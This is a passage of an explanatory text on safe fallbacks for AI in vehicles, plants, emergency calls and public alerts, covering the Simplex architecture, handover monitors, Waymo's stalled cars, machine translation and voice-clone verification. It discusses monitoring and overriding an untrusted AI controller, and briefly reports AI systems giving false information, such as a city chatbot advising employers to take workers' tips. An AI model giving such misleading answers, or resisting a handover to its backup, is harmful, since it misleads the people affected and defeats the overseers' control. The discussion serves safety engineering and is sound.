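A car's pedestrian detector, by contrast, has to be a learned component, because nobody can write the rule for recognising a person, and a car that braked at speed for every solid object near its path would be dangerous in traffic. A large fleet meets enough pedestrians for the maker to measure the common failures, but averages can hide a weak spot. The Insurance Institute's study, for example, found no evidence that automatic braking helped in the dark on unlit roads. The maker therefore has to limit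 what depends on the detector, with a second kind of sensor, a lower speed in the dark, or a driver who is paying attention. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers how to apply the car industry's general safety standard to AI systems like this one. A slow warehouse truck can do without a learned detector, because it can carry a laser scanner that stops it when anything enters the space ahead, and an unnecessary stop delays it by only a few seconds.

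Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, lies between the two. It is common enough for a hospital to measure how well its warning software works. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a widely used prediction model on about 38,000 hospital stays, some 2,550 of which involved sepsis. The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Other software may do much better. In a 2022 study of a different system at five American hospitals, death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower among sepsis patients whose alert a clinician had confirmed within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. The study was not a randomised trial, so part of that gap may reflect which patients got prompt attention.

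Nurses in Britain add up points for breathing rate, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness, and a patient who scores five or more needs an urgent review. The score is cruder than a good model and can miss early cases, but nurses can work it out with a pen and a chart. A hospital should choose its software on measured results and keep the score as the fallback. Nurses should work out the score before they look at the software's result, so that a reassuring result does not stop them from calling a doctor.

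## Handing control from AI to a simpler controller

A bell or a paper score can work alongside AI software without interfering with it. A backup is harder to run alongside an AI that controls a vehicle or a chemical process, because only one controller can set the brakes or the valves at a time. If the AI goes wrong, something has to detect the problem and switch control to the backup while the vehicle is still moving or the process is still running.

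### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues proposed it in the 1990s so that engineers could safely try out new control software on dangerous equipment, and Sha set out the general idea in a 2001 paper. It has a high-performance controller, which may be an AI, a safe controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that chooses between them. In a warehouse truck, it would work like this:

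1. The AI reads the sensors and proposes a speed and direction.
2. The decision module works out where the truck could be by the next check, and how fast it could be going, if it obeyed.
3. If the safe controller could still stop the truck in time from there, the command goes through.
4. If not, the module discards the command and the safe controller takes over.
5. The AI gets control back once the truck is well clear of danger.

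Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts the list first, and a small verified checker confirms that the result is in order and has no missing items. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, a slow program that has been proven correct sorts the list instead. A steering command is harder to check because there is often no single right answer, but the checker can still reject any command that might leave the safe controller unable to recover.

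The safe controller can be much less capable than the AI; the truck's only has to brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry in capability fundamental to Simplex. A summary of the 2001 paper by Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, makes the related point that a simple and reliable core matters more than the degree of diversity.

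The simpler controller can still be complex. Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a second one based on the older 747's. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions that the second can handle. The second controller is more complex than a relay, but airlines had used the 747's control rules for over 25 years, and engineers understood them well.

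Littlewood and Rushby's bound on two-channel systems partly applies to this design. The decision module and safe controller together act as the channel that may be perfect, so the chance that a dangerous command gets through is at most *p* × *q*. The bound does not cover a handover at the wrong moment, because the AI can't rescue the truck once the safe controller has taken over.

### The recoverable region

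The recoverable region is the set of states from which the safe controller can still bring the system to safety. For a truck driving towards an obstacle, a state is in the region if

*d* ≥ *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *d* is the clear distance ahead, *v* the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the rate at which the brakes slow the truck. The reaction time includes the wait for the next check, the calculation and the delay before the brakes bite. With a reaction time of half a second, and brakes that take off 2 metres per second every second on a dry floor and half that on a wet one, the truck needs these distances:

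| Speed (metres per second) | Dry floor | Wet floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 m | 1 m |
| 2 | 2 m | 3 m |
| 3 | 3.75 m | 6 m |

A truck moving at 2 metres per second with 2.5 metres of clear floor ahead is therefore inside the region when the floor is dry but outside it when the floor is wet. The decision module must also allow for what the AI might do before the brakes take effect. If the truck can speed up by 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2.7 metres on the dry floor instead of 2.

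Faults in the machine can shrink the region, as a wet floor does. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can make a switching rule fail if it was designed for a machine without faults. Their version adds a monitor for such failures and a backup controller that tolerates some of them.

The engineer could assume that the floor is always wet, but the truck would then have to slow down earlier than necessary on most days. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) work on this problem for mobile robots in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. Their system calculates the region for current conditions while the robot is running and can switch between several safe controllers. It kept the robot safe when they deliberately introduced faults. The drawback is a more complicated decision module, which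 has to identify the conditions correctly.

### A backup that needs no switch

A protection system needs no handover. The relay that cuts the compressor's power when gas reaches the limit is always connected, and it works the same way whether an AI, a person or nobody is running the compressor.

A standby controller helps only if the decision module detects the problem, the switch works and the standby works. With invented failure rates of 5 per cent, 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent for these three steps, about 6 per cent of the AI's dangerous failures would not be stopped. With a protection system that fails on 1 per cent of demands, the figure would be only 1 per cent.

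Most protection systems can only stop the equipment they protect. An aircraft in flight or a patient's ventilator can't safely stop, so it needs a standby controller that can keep it running. The standby should run all the time with its output disconnected, so that staff can see if it has stopped working. Where stopping is safe but expensive, an owner may want both a standby to keep the process going and a protection system in case the handover fails.

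### Neural networks and safety functions on one computer

Simplex is no use if a fault in the AI can also disable the safe controller. Sha therefore requires engineers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the safe controller or make it run late. The obvious safeguard is to run the two on separate computers, but small robots and drones may not have the space or power for a second one.

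In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) put both controllers on one circuit board. A hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into separate virtual machines, keeps them apart. One virtual machine runs the neural network and handles any internet connection, and the designers treat everything in it as untrustworthy. The other runs the safe controller and the decision module and controls the motors, so the neural network can only propose commands.

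The researchers first tested the design on a pendulum that has to balance upright at the end of a rotating arm. The decision module combines two angles and their rates of change into one index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. The safe controller takes over when the index reaches 1, and the network gets control back when it falls below 0.1. When the researchers gave the pendulum a hard push, the network drove it towards instability, and the safe controller steadied it and then returned control to the network.

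The network had to return a command every 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured round trips took 3.98 milliseconds. Those trips are equivalent to only 40 seconds of operation, so a longer test might well have included a late command. The decision module checks for new commands and can switch to the safe controller when one is late.

The second test used a small rover in a corridor about 20 metres long. Here the safe half works mainly as a speed limiter. As a laser scanner detects obstacles closer to the rover, the safe half caps its speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and finally stops it until a person acknowledges the stop. The rover approached a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second and stopped before reaching it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe half ordered a stop within a tenth of a second. In a simulated attack that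 doubled the network's maximum speed, the safe half still enforced its limits and the rover finished the course.

These tests show that the design can work on a small board, but they were too few to estimate how often it would fail. The "attack" only changed a number through a channel the researchers had provided, and they did not test whether an intruder could break through the hypervisor. They also left out step 2 for the pendulum, so the module reacted to the pendulum's current state instead of predicting the next one. They say that guaranteeing stability requires the prediction, but that leaving it out never caused a problem in their tests. Three of the seven authors have a financial interest in the company that makes the hypervisor.

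The two halves still share the board, its power supply, the hypervisor and the motors. On the rover, both also run the same version of Linux and rely on the same laser scanner. If the scanner overestimated the distance to a wall, the network and the safe controller would both drive the rover into it. Nesti and colleagues think this would happen only if the scanner malfunctioned or someone deliberately interfered with it, and they recommend a separate check for sensor faults. A cheap bumper switch wired to the motors' power supply would limit the damage from a collision even if the whole board had failed.

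### Knowing that the AI has failed

Simplex has the great advantage that it does not need to know whether the AI is right. If the truck is too fast for the space ahead, the safe controller brakes, whatever the reason. But this works only if the danger shows up in a measurement before it is too late. For other errors, designers have to look for signs that the AI itself has failed, and each sign misses something:

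| Sign of failure | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| No output, or late output | A crash or an overloaded server | A wrong answer that arrives on time |
| Output outside fixed limits | An impossible valve setting | A plausible but wrong setting |
| A reading close to its limit | Any error that moves the reading | An error that affects nothing anyone measures |
| Disagreement with a simple calculation | A large error | An error that the calculation shares |
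| The AI's own estimate of its uncertainty | Some unfamiliar situations | A confident mistake |

The AI's own confidence score is the weakest basis for a handover, because the fault that makes its output wrong may also make the score high. The fuel computers on the Airbus A340 had a similar problem.

A summary that omits the gas alarm passes most of these tests. Comparing the summary with the list of active alarms would reveal the omission, unless the detector's message never reached the server. In that case the list would also lack the alarm, and only the bell would warn anyone.

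Designers also have to decide how strong a warning sign must be to trigger a handover. A more sensitive trigger can make the system less safe, because handovers can also cause harm. Suppose an AI driving a truck makes one dangerous error every 10,000 hours, half of such errors would injure someone, and a monitor catches nearly all of them. The monitor then prevents about 0.5 injuries per 10,000 hours. If it also stops the truck unnecessarily once every 100 hours, and one in 1,000 sudden stops injures someone, the false alarms cause 0.1 injuries over the same period. A more sensitive setting that stopped the truck unnecessarily every 10 hours would cause one injury and prevent only about 0.5, so the truck would be safer without the monitor.

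Nesti and colleagues made this kind of compromise by keeping the rover's safety zones small at the sides, because larger zones would have caused many false stops in a corridor only about two metres wide. The small zones were acceptable because the network normally drove the rover at no more than 1 metre per second.

A system with a single threshold may also switch back and forth rapidly. Using separate thresholds for taking control and returning it, such as the pendulum's 1 and 0.1, prevents this, just as the gas alarm's margin stops it from flickering. A safety filter instead adjusts each AI command just enough to keep the system safe, but Jäger and colleagues note that filters can make the controls chatter too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes designs in which the two halves share information to avoid unnecessary handovers. That may help, but every such link needs to be checked in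 case it lets one half pass false information to the other.

### Who may order the change

Where switching to the backup is safe, it should be easy to trigger and hard to block. The decision module must be able to switch on its own when there are only seconds to act, and anyone nearby should have a button to trigger the switch when the sensors miss a danger. The AI may request a handover but should have no way to prevent or cancel one.

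Returning control to the AI is less urgent and needs more care. After a brief disturbance, like a push on the pendulum, it is reasonable to return control automatically. If the cause is unknown, a person should find out what happened first, since the same error may recur as soon as the AI resumes control. The rover's designers required a person to acknowledge a full stop but let the system apply and lift speed limits automatically.

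A backup that is itself hazardous should be harder to trigger. If anyone can stop every vehicle in a city with a single command, an attacker will want to send that command. Stopping one vehicle should be easy, but stopping the whole fleet at once should require a second person's approval.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

As one fallback, Waymo's driverless taxis can request advice from a remote human assistant when it is unclear what to do. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many of its traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In some cases, however, a car requests confirmation from an assistant that it can go, and waits for an answer.

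Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that signals began to fail around noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and more than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself.

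The stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation, according to the county's transport authority (SFCTA, 2026). The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call.

At a hearing in March, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants for some 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). That can be enough if the cars need help at different times. If all 70 assistants are on duty and each answer takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If 829 cars requested help at once, the last would wait about six minutes. If requests arrived at 150 a minute, the queue would grow by 10 a minute, and after an hour a new request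 would wait more than four minutes. Stationary cars also cause traffic jams, which can lead to more requests.

The power cut was therefore a common cause that made hundreds of cars need help at the same time, which slowed the help. A company that estimated its staffing from ordinary days would have missed this.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called the incident an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. That seems right about how the cars drove, but someone also decided what a car should do while it waits, and a car that stops in the lane in front of an ambulance is not in a safe state. Stopping may also be a good fallback for one car but a bad one when several hundred cars do it. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, argues that the industry's standard definitions should set a minimum for what counts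 as a safe stop.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there ask for less help. Trusting the cars more at dark signals is sensible given the 7,000 successful crossings, but it may not help much in an earthquake or a flood, when the cars would face different problems. The assistants might also be unreachable. The December power cut knocked out mobile phone networks too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

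A more robust design would limit how long each car waits for an answer. After 20 seconds, for example, the car would follow a fixed rule, such as clearing the junction and pulling over at the first safe place. It would still need its learned software to do that, but not a phone signal or an available assistant. Emergency services also need a way to reach the company that bypasses the overloaded queue. A 2024 California law required operators to provide, by July 2026, a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds.

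### The December 2025 guidance for industry

In the same month, nine government agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on AI in industrial control, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The advice is voluntary.

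The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because these models can make up plausible but false information. The agencies are less concerned about smaller predictive models, which many plants already use to spot failing equipment.

The guidance tells operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance drops too low, and to have a way to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. The right thresholds depend on how much harm an unnecessary switch does in a particular plant, and the guidance does not suggest figures. It does tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real problems.

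The agencies also prefer that the plant send readings out to the AI system without giving the AI a permanent connection back into the plant's network. The gas alarm's summariser could work this way, receiving copies of the readings. An intruder who took it over could then write a misleading summary but could not change the detector's limit or silence the bell.

The guidance advises operators to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features and state when they can do so. It also advises them to ask whether a product works without a constant internet connection. These steps matter because manufacturers now build AI into ordinary equipment. According to the guidance, some small industrial controllers already run trained models for tasks that include "maintaining a known safe state". A plant that turns off its main AI system could therefore fall back on a controller that also uses AI.

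### Learned control at a Japanese chemical plant

A one-way link works for AI that gives advice, but an AI that runs a process has to send commands back. The guidance recommends limiting such control unless a person is involved, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice.

In early 2022, an AI controlled a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. Yokogawa, which developed the controller with a Japanese research institute, says conventional automation had not been able to handle this part of the process (Yokogawa, 2022). Operators had set the valves by hand and adjusted them when rain or snow changed the temperature.

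The team trained the AI on a simulator and compared its decisions with past operating records. They then ran it on live data, with experienced operators judging its instructions, before connecting it to the real plant. The existing interlocks, which block unsafe operations, stayed in place, and the control system still worked with the plant's emergency shut-off equipment. The team also planned what to do if the AI malfunctioned. Over the 840 hours, the AI needed essentially no human intervention and the products met their standards.

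Yokogawa (2023) announced that the plant's owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, had formally adopted the controller after a further test lasting almost a year. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes the controller as an ordinary part of the plant's operations.

The supplier has an interest in this account, but the year of use and the customer's decision to keep the controller are good evidence that it works. They are much weaker evidence that it is safe by itself. By the 3/*p* rule for failure-free tests, 840 trouble-free hours are only enough to conclude that dangerous failures happen less than once every 280 hours. With 8,000 hours, or most of a year, the limit would still be about once every 2,700 hours. The separate interlocks are therefore important, because they let the plant benefit from the AI without having to prove that it almost never fails.

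The arrangement also fits most of the agencies' later advice. The controller is not a language model, people monitored it, and the plant had planned for its failure. If the AI fails, the interlocks and shut-off equipment can make the column safe. But conventional automation could not run this part of the column, so to keep it producing, the plant needs operators who can still set the valves by hand. They get less practice at this as the AI works better.

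## Messages, calls and alerts that pass through AI

When AI changes a message, there may be nothing to measure that would reveal the error, whereas a laser scanner can detect when AI steers a truck too close to a wall. For example, a caller says "fifteen", AI changes it to a clear "fifty", and the dispatcher sends the ambulance to the wrong house. If the line had crackled instead, the dispatcher would have asked the caller to repeat the number.

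Faults that people can hear are much less dangerous than faults they can't. In an invented example, an old phone line garbles the address on 10 per cent of emergency calls. The dispatcher notices 95 per cent of the garbled addresses and gets them right on the second try, so 0.5 per cent of ambulances go to the wrong place. A new line with AI noise removal alters only 1 per cent of addresses, but the altered addresses sound clean and the dispatcher notices only 20 per cent of them. The new line therefore sends more ambulances to the wrong place, 0.8 per cent, even though it gets a tenth as many addresses wrong.

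### Altering, selecting and composing

| What the AI does | Examples | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alters a message | Translation, speech compression, noise removal | The message arrives with a different meaning |
| Selects messages | Call screening, triage, summaries | The message arrives late or never, and the recipient doesn't know it existed |
| Composes messages | Agents that write warnings or answer callers | The recipient gets an answer that no responsible person gave |

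A fixed rule can sometimes get an important message past a filter. For example, iPhones can silence calls from unknown numbers, which might include a dispatcher ringing back after a dropped emergency call. Apple therefore turns the setting off for 24 hours after the user makes an emergency call. The rule doesn't help a neighbour who hasn't made an emergency call, and their phone could still silence a call telling them to evacuate.

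AI summaries can change what a message says. In December 2024, an Apple feature that summarized phone notifications turned BBC headlines into a false report that a murder suspect had shot himself. Apple suspended the feature for news the next month.

Messages written by AI have been wrong even in official channels. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that New York City's AI chatbot was telling employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, which is illegal. Replies from an AI agent can also be dangerous. If the control room orders a worker to leave the compressor building and the worker's agent answers "received", the operator may think the worker has read the order. A plant should count only an acknowledgement that a person has to make, such as pressing a button at the assembly point.

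### Scanners that changed digits

Machines without AI can also make clean-looking errors. In July 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a building plan on a Xerox office machine. In the copy, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, while a much larger room next to it was labelled 14. Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* also shows a cost table in which a 65 became an 85. The wrong digits were sharp and neatly placed, so a reader could spot them only by noticing that a number made no sense.

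To keep files small, the software cut each page into small images, grouped those that looked alike and stored one image per group. If it put a 6 in a group of 8s, the file showed a perfect 8 where the 6 had been. A more accurate version of the method also stores the differences between each original and the shared image, which would have corrected the error.

Xerox's support staff had never heard of the problem. The company then said in a question-and-answer sheet that wrong characters were unlikely at the factory settings. Kriesel later found them in all three compression modes, as he reported in *All three compression modes mangling numbers on Xerox WorkCentre 7545*. Xerox confirmed an eight-year-old software bug and issued patches for hundreds of thousands of machines. The patches removed the pattern matching. According to Kriesel, Germany's federal information security office banned the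 file format, JBIG2, for archiving in March 2015. The ban was broader than the bug required, since JBIG2 can also store a page exactly.

One of the scanner models that Kriesel tested made the same errors every time, so scanning a page twice and comparing the results would not have exposed them. Ordinary copying and faxing were unaffected. Offices could check their files against the paper originals only if they had not shredded them.

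### Speech that sounds clean but is wrong

Most mobile calls use compression that engineers designed by hand, typically at around 10 kilobits per second or more. Learned compression can use far less, because a neural network at the receiving end generates the speech from a compact code. *From Hallucination to Articulation* (2026) describes how, when the code is too small, the network can produce a plausible speech sound that differs from the one the speaker made. If each piece of code covers a fifth of a second, for example, a short consonant can get lost.

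The risk depends on how much the system compresses speech. In *Decoder-Side Semantic Conditioning for Low-Bitrate Neural Speech Compression* (2025), the word error rate above 2 kilobits per second was 4.25 per cent, the same as for the original recording. In *SPG-Codec*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) reduced word errors by up to a tenth at 1.5 kilobits per second by guiding the compression with a model of what people say, but the benefit shrank rapidly above 6 kilobits per second. Learned compression is therefore a poor reason to distrust an ordinary mobile call. It matters more for satellite links, where capacity is scarce and a caller may have no other way to reach help. Average error rates can also hide serious mistakes, because hearing "fifteen" as "fifty" counts the same as hearing "the" as "a".

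Noise removal can invent words too. *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (2026) addresses this fault in systems built on language models. An emergency centre can easily guard against it by keeping the unprocessed sound and giving the dispatcher a button to hear it. That doesn't work when the caller's phone compresses the sound, because the original never leaves the phone.

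### Meaning lost in translation and rewriting

A message may pass through several AI systems in a row. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had language models translate texts back and forth repeatedly and found that the information became distorted. Adding more languages or models often made the distortion worse. Even if noise removal, compression, transcription, translation and summarising each preserve the crucial detail 99 per cent of the time, and fail independently, about one message in twenty arrives with the detail wrong.

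Translation can also change how urgent a message seems. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026) translated 100 emergency scenarios into 29 languages and asked people and a language model to judge their urgency. For one scenario, people chose "High" in every language they assessed, while the model's ratings ranged from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". The model was a small Llama 3.2 model from Meta, and today's best models would probably do much better. But a charity or a small town may well run a small model, because it is cheap and works without an internet connection.

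Ticona and Anastasopoulos also found that the systems translated into English better than out of it. An emergency service that relies on such a system may therefore understand callers better than they understand its instructions.

### Warning the public in several languages

About 26 million people in the United States have a limited ability to understand English, according to *Weather Safety* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The National Weather Service sends its phone alerts in English and Spanish. Between December 2019 and December 2024, state and local authorities sent most of their phone alerts, which can include evacuation orders, in English only.

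The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone networks, chose fixed templates to reach more people. Its *Wireless Emergency Alerts and the Emergency Alert System* (2025) covers 18 kinds of alert, including those for tornadoes, fires and 911 outages, in English, 13 other languages and American Sign Language. Professional translators prepared the texts. The sender picks a template and fills in the agency's name, the place, the time and, if useful, a web link. The phone shows the stored text in the user's language, followed by the English version.

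Each of the 18 messages has 15 written versions, counting both ways of writing Chinese, for a total of 270 texts. A few native speakers of each language can check them all before any emergency.

The Weather Service uses machine translation on an experimental website. *From Binary to Bilingual* (Trujillo-Falcón, Bozeman and colleagues, 2025) describes how forecasters in Puerto Rico trained a model by correcting its Spanish drafts. Translating a hurricane advisory took 45 minutes to an hour by hand and 5 to 7 minutes with the model, including human review. Without the review, a translation takes about one minute, according to MeriTalk.

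| | Fixed templates | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Carriers must support them by 12 June 2028 | In use on an experimental website |
| Languages | 13, plus American Sign Language | Up to 12, depending on the forecast office |
| Delay when a warning goes out | None for translation | About a minute |
| Adding a language | A new decision by the regulator, then work by carriers | About three months of initial training |
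| What it can express | 18 kinds of alert, with the filled-in details untranslated | Anything the forecaster writes |

The templates are therefore faster to use in an emergency but much slower to introduce or change. The FCC adopted them in January 2025, but MultiLingual reported that they then stalled awaiting official publication. Publication came only in December, when the carriers' 30 months to comply began. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Sets Compliance Deadline* (2026) confirms the June 2028 deadline.

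The templates also leave gaps in what authorities can say. The FCC rejected general templates for evacuating or sheltering indoors, because an order with no reason attached could confuse people. It has not decided whether to add an "all clear" template. When a worker in Hawaii sent a false warning of a missile attack in January 2018, the state took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because nobody had prepared one.

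A group representing emergency call centres wanted a space for an alternative phone number to use during 911 outages. The FCC declined, saying the web link could lead to one. But someone who loses data service along with 911 can't open the link.

The alert templates cover all ten languages on the Weather Service's priority list except Somali. Under the FCC's rules, a phone set to a language with no template must show the alert in English.

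Machine translation would fill many of these gaps, but it is difficult to check. The Weather Service's supplier scored the reviewed hurricane translations at 99 per cent, but it does not calculate that score for translations sent out without review. The agency therefore has a separate model translate the text back into English and compares the result with the original. In one example, the French version of "Tropical Weather Outlook" came back as "Tropical weather forecast". The Spanish version exactly matched a human translator's, yet it scored 0.72 out of 1 on one automatic measure of meaning, while the French scored 0.94. Trujillo-Falcón and colleagues chose this short phrase to show how such measures behave, so it is weak evidence of the system's overall quality, but it shows that a score can be high despite a change of meaning that a person reading the two English phrases would notice.

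The translation service can also stop for reasons unrelated to language. In 2025 the Weather Service stopped its translations for a time because the supplier's contract had lapsed, The Banner reported. By December about a quarter of its forecast offices were taking part in the translation project, or 31 offices according to Trujillo-Falcón (2026). The project translates some of the forecasts, watches and warnings that the agency issues outside phone and broadcast alerts, according to GAO.

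The FCC has ruled out machine translation for phone alerts for now but says it will keep examining it. ATIS, a telecoms standards body, also calls for more study in its *Reply Comments* (2025). Machine translation would work well alongside checked templates. The phone could show the template at once, with a link to a machine translation of the local details and the English original beside it. If the translation was wrong or the link was dead, people would still know from the template that, for example, a flood was coming.

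### AI in emergency calls

Some emergency services already use AI translation. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to a 911 centre in Ohio that accepts text messages in 55 languages and translates them automatically. The software company had given the staff no data on how accurate the translations were. The company said the software was meant to reduce response times, but nobody was measuring whether it did.

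Two visitors had trouble using the system in their own languages. It was built for formal Arabic, but people usually text in their local dialect. It recognised Nepali only in the Devanagari script, but most local Nepali speakers text in Latin letters. The dispatcher sees both the original and the translation but usually can't read the original. The person asking for help isn't told that a machine is translating and never sees the translation, so neither is well placed to catch an error.

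This centre's fallback is human interpreters for voice calls, who helped with about 4,000 of the 670,000 calls in 2024. Dispatchers ask people who text whether they can safely call instead. Someone hiding from an attacker can't, and for them a rough translation may be much better than none. The centre could make translated texts safer by showing the sender which language the software has detected and asking them to confirm the address, with the house number in digits.

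The best evidence on AI that listens to calls comes from Copenhagen, where Stig Blomberg and colleagues tested software that recognises cardiac arrest from what callers say. In a 2019 study of about 108,000 recorded calls, the software recognised 84 per cent of cardiac arrests, compared with 73 per cent for the dispatchers, and was about 10 seconds faster. Faster recognition helps because the dispatcher can tell the caller to start chest compressions sooner.

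The team then ran a randomised trial, published in 2021, in which dispatchers saw the software's alerts on some calls and not on others. When they saw the alerts, dispatchers recognised 93.1 per cent of the cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, compared with 90.5 per cent when they did not. The difference could have been due to chance. Fewer than one in five alerts was for a real cardiac arrest, which may have led dispatchers to give them little weight. Better software could change this, but a centre should measure what happens to patients as well as how often the software is right.

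The software in the Copenhagen design only adds alerts, so if it fails, the dispatcher still hears the caller. A system that answers calls and decides which ones reach a person is riskier, because a mistake can keep the caller from reaching anyone. It may still be worth having when every dispatcher is busy and the call would otherwise go unanswered. In that case, the caller should be able to press a key to join the queue for a person, whether or not the software classifies the call as urgent.

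### How phones can return to non-AI operation

AI is also entering the radio link between phones and masts. 3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, studied this in its technical report 38.843 and made fallback part of the design. One use is choosing the best radio beam. A modern mast can point a signal in many narrow directions, and phones normally measure the beams to find the strongest. With AI, it works roughly like this:

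1. The mast sends test signals on some of its beams, say 16 out of 64. A model in the phone or the mast predicts which of the 64 would be strongest.
2. From time to time, the mast tests more beams, and the system compares the prediction with the measurements.
3. If the predictions are wrong too often, the network or the phone switches to another model or turns the AI function off. The threshold involves the same compromise between missed faults and unnecessary switches as in a control system.
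4. The phone goes back to conventional measurement. This takes up more radio time, so the mast has less left for calls and data.

This fallback is easier to trust than many others because the conventional method is already in wide use. Engineers can also routinely measure a beam's strength, unlike the accuracy of a translation. If the AI picks a bad beam, the signal gets weaker. The phone checks each block of data against a short code sent with it and asks for a damaged block again, so a bad prediction slows or drops the connection rather than changing what a message says.

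The conventional mode shares the phone, mast, power supply and core network with the AI mode, so it would not have helped Rogers customers in 2022, whose phones had a good signal but whose network could not complete their calls.

### Checking who is speaking

People used to treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, but AI can now copy a voice from a short recording. In a 2025 study by Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, listeners judged a cloned voice to be the same person as the real one about 80 per cent of the time. Video can also be faked. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with faked senior colleagues.

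Software that detects fake voices can help, but it is another machine-learning system, and forgers can practise fooling it. Two older methods don't depend on how the voice sounds.

The first fallback is to hang up and call back on a number from your own records, because callers can fake the number on the screen. The call back should use a different phone if possible. On older British landlines, a fraudster could stay on the line after the victim hung up and receive the victim's next call. Calling back fails if an attacker has taken over the real person's number, and it takes time that a control room may not have.

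The other way to verify a caller is to agree on words in advance. The FBI has recommended since 2024 that families choose a secret word or phrase. A workplace can do better with a numbered list of random words on paper. The person receiving the call asks for the word at a particular number, and both sides then cross it out. If each word is drawn from 1,000 possibilities, an impostor has one chance in 1,000 of guessing it. People should exchange the list in person and keep it out of email, where an intruder or an AI agent might read it. In an emergency, a question about a shared memory can serve instead. In 2024, a Ferrari executive suspicious of a caller claiming to be the company's chief executive asked him which book he had recently recommended, and the caller hung up.

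These checks should apply to orders that make things more dangerous. If a caller who sounds like the plant manager wants the gas alarm switched off, the operator should refuse until the caller has passed the check. If the same voice says to leave the building, people should leave first and check later. A false evacuation loses an hour's work, although a plant that has many of them will need a stricter rule.

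Computers can authenticate written alerts more reliably than people can recognise voices. The sender's computer adds a digital signature, and the receiver's computer rejects the message if even one character has changed. The FCC's *Modernization of the Nation's Alerting Systems* (2026) proposes that all alerts on American radio and television be authenticated before stations transmit them. A signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true, so the false missile warning in Hawaii would have passed this check. The signature also no longer covers the text once an AI has translated or summarised it. The sender can avoid this problem by signing the number of a stored template and the details to fill in.

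Broadcasters receive these alerts over the internet and by listening to one another's transmissions, with each station passing the alert on. This relay still works when the internet fails, as long as enough stations stay on the air. If authenticating an alert requires an internet connection, broadcasters could lose that fallback.

### Crisis lines between governments

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments set up a direct line the next year and chose text over speech. Each side wrote in its own language, and the other side's translators worked from the original. Leaders could reread a message and did not have to rely on an interpreter's hurried version. The main cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Operators tested the line every hour.

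The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed CATALINK, a more robust link between the leaders of nuclear-armed states. CATALINK would send short encrypted messages by whatever route still worked, including radio if the internet was down. The designs would be public so that each government could inspect the equipment itself. A government is unlikely to trust its survival to a device that only the rival who built it can examine.

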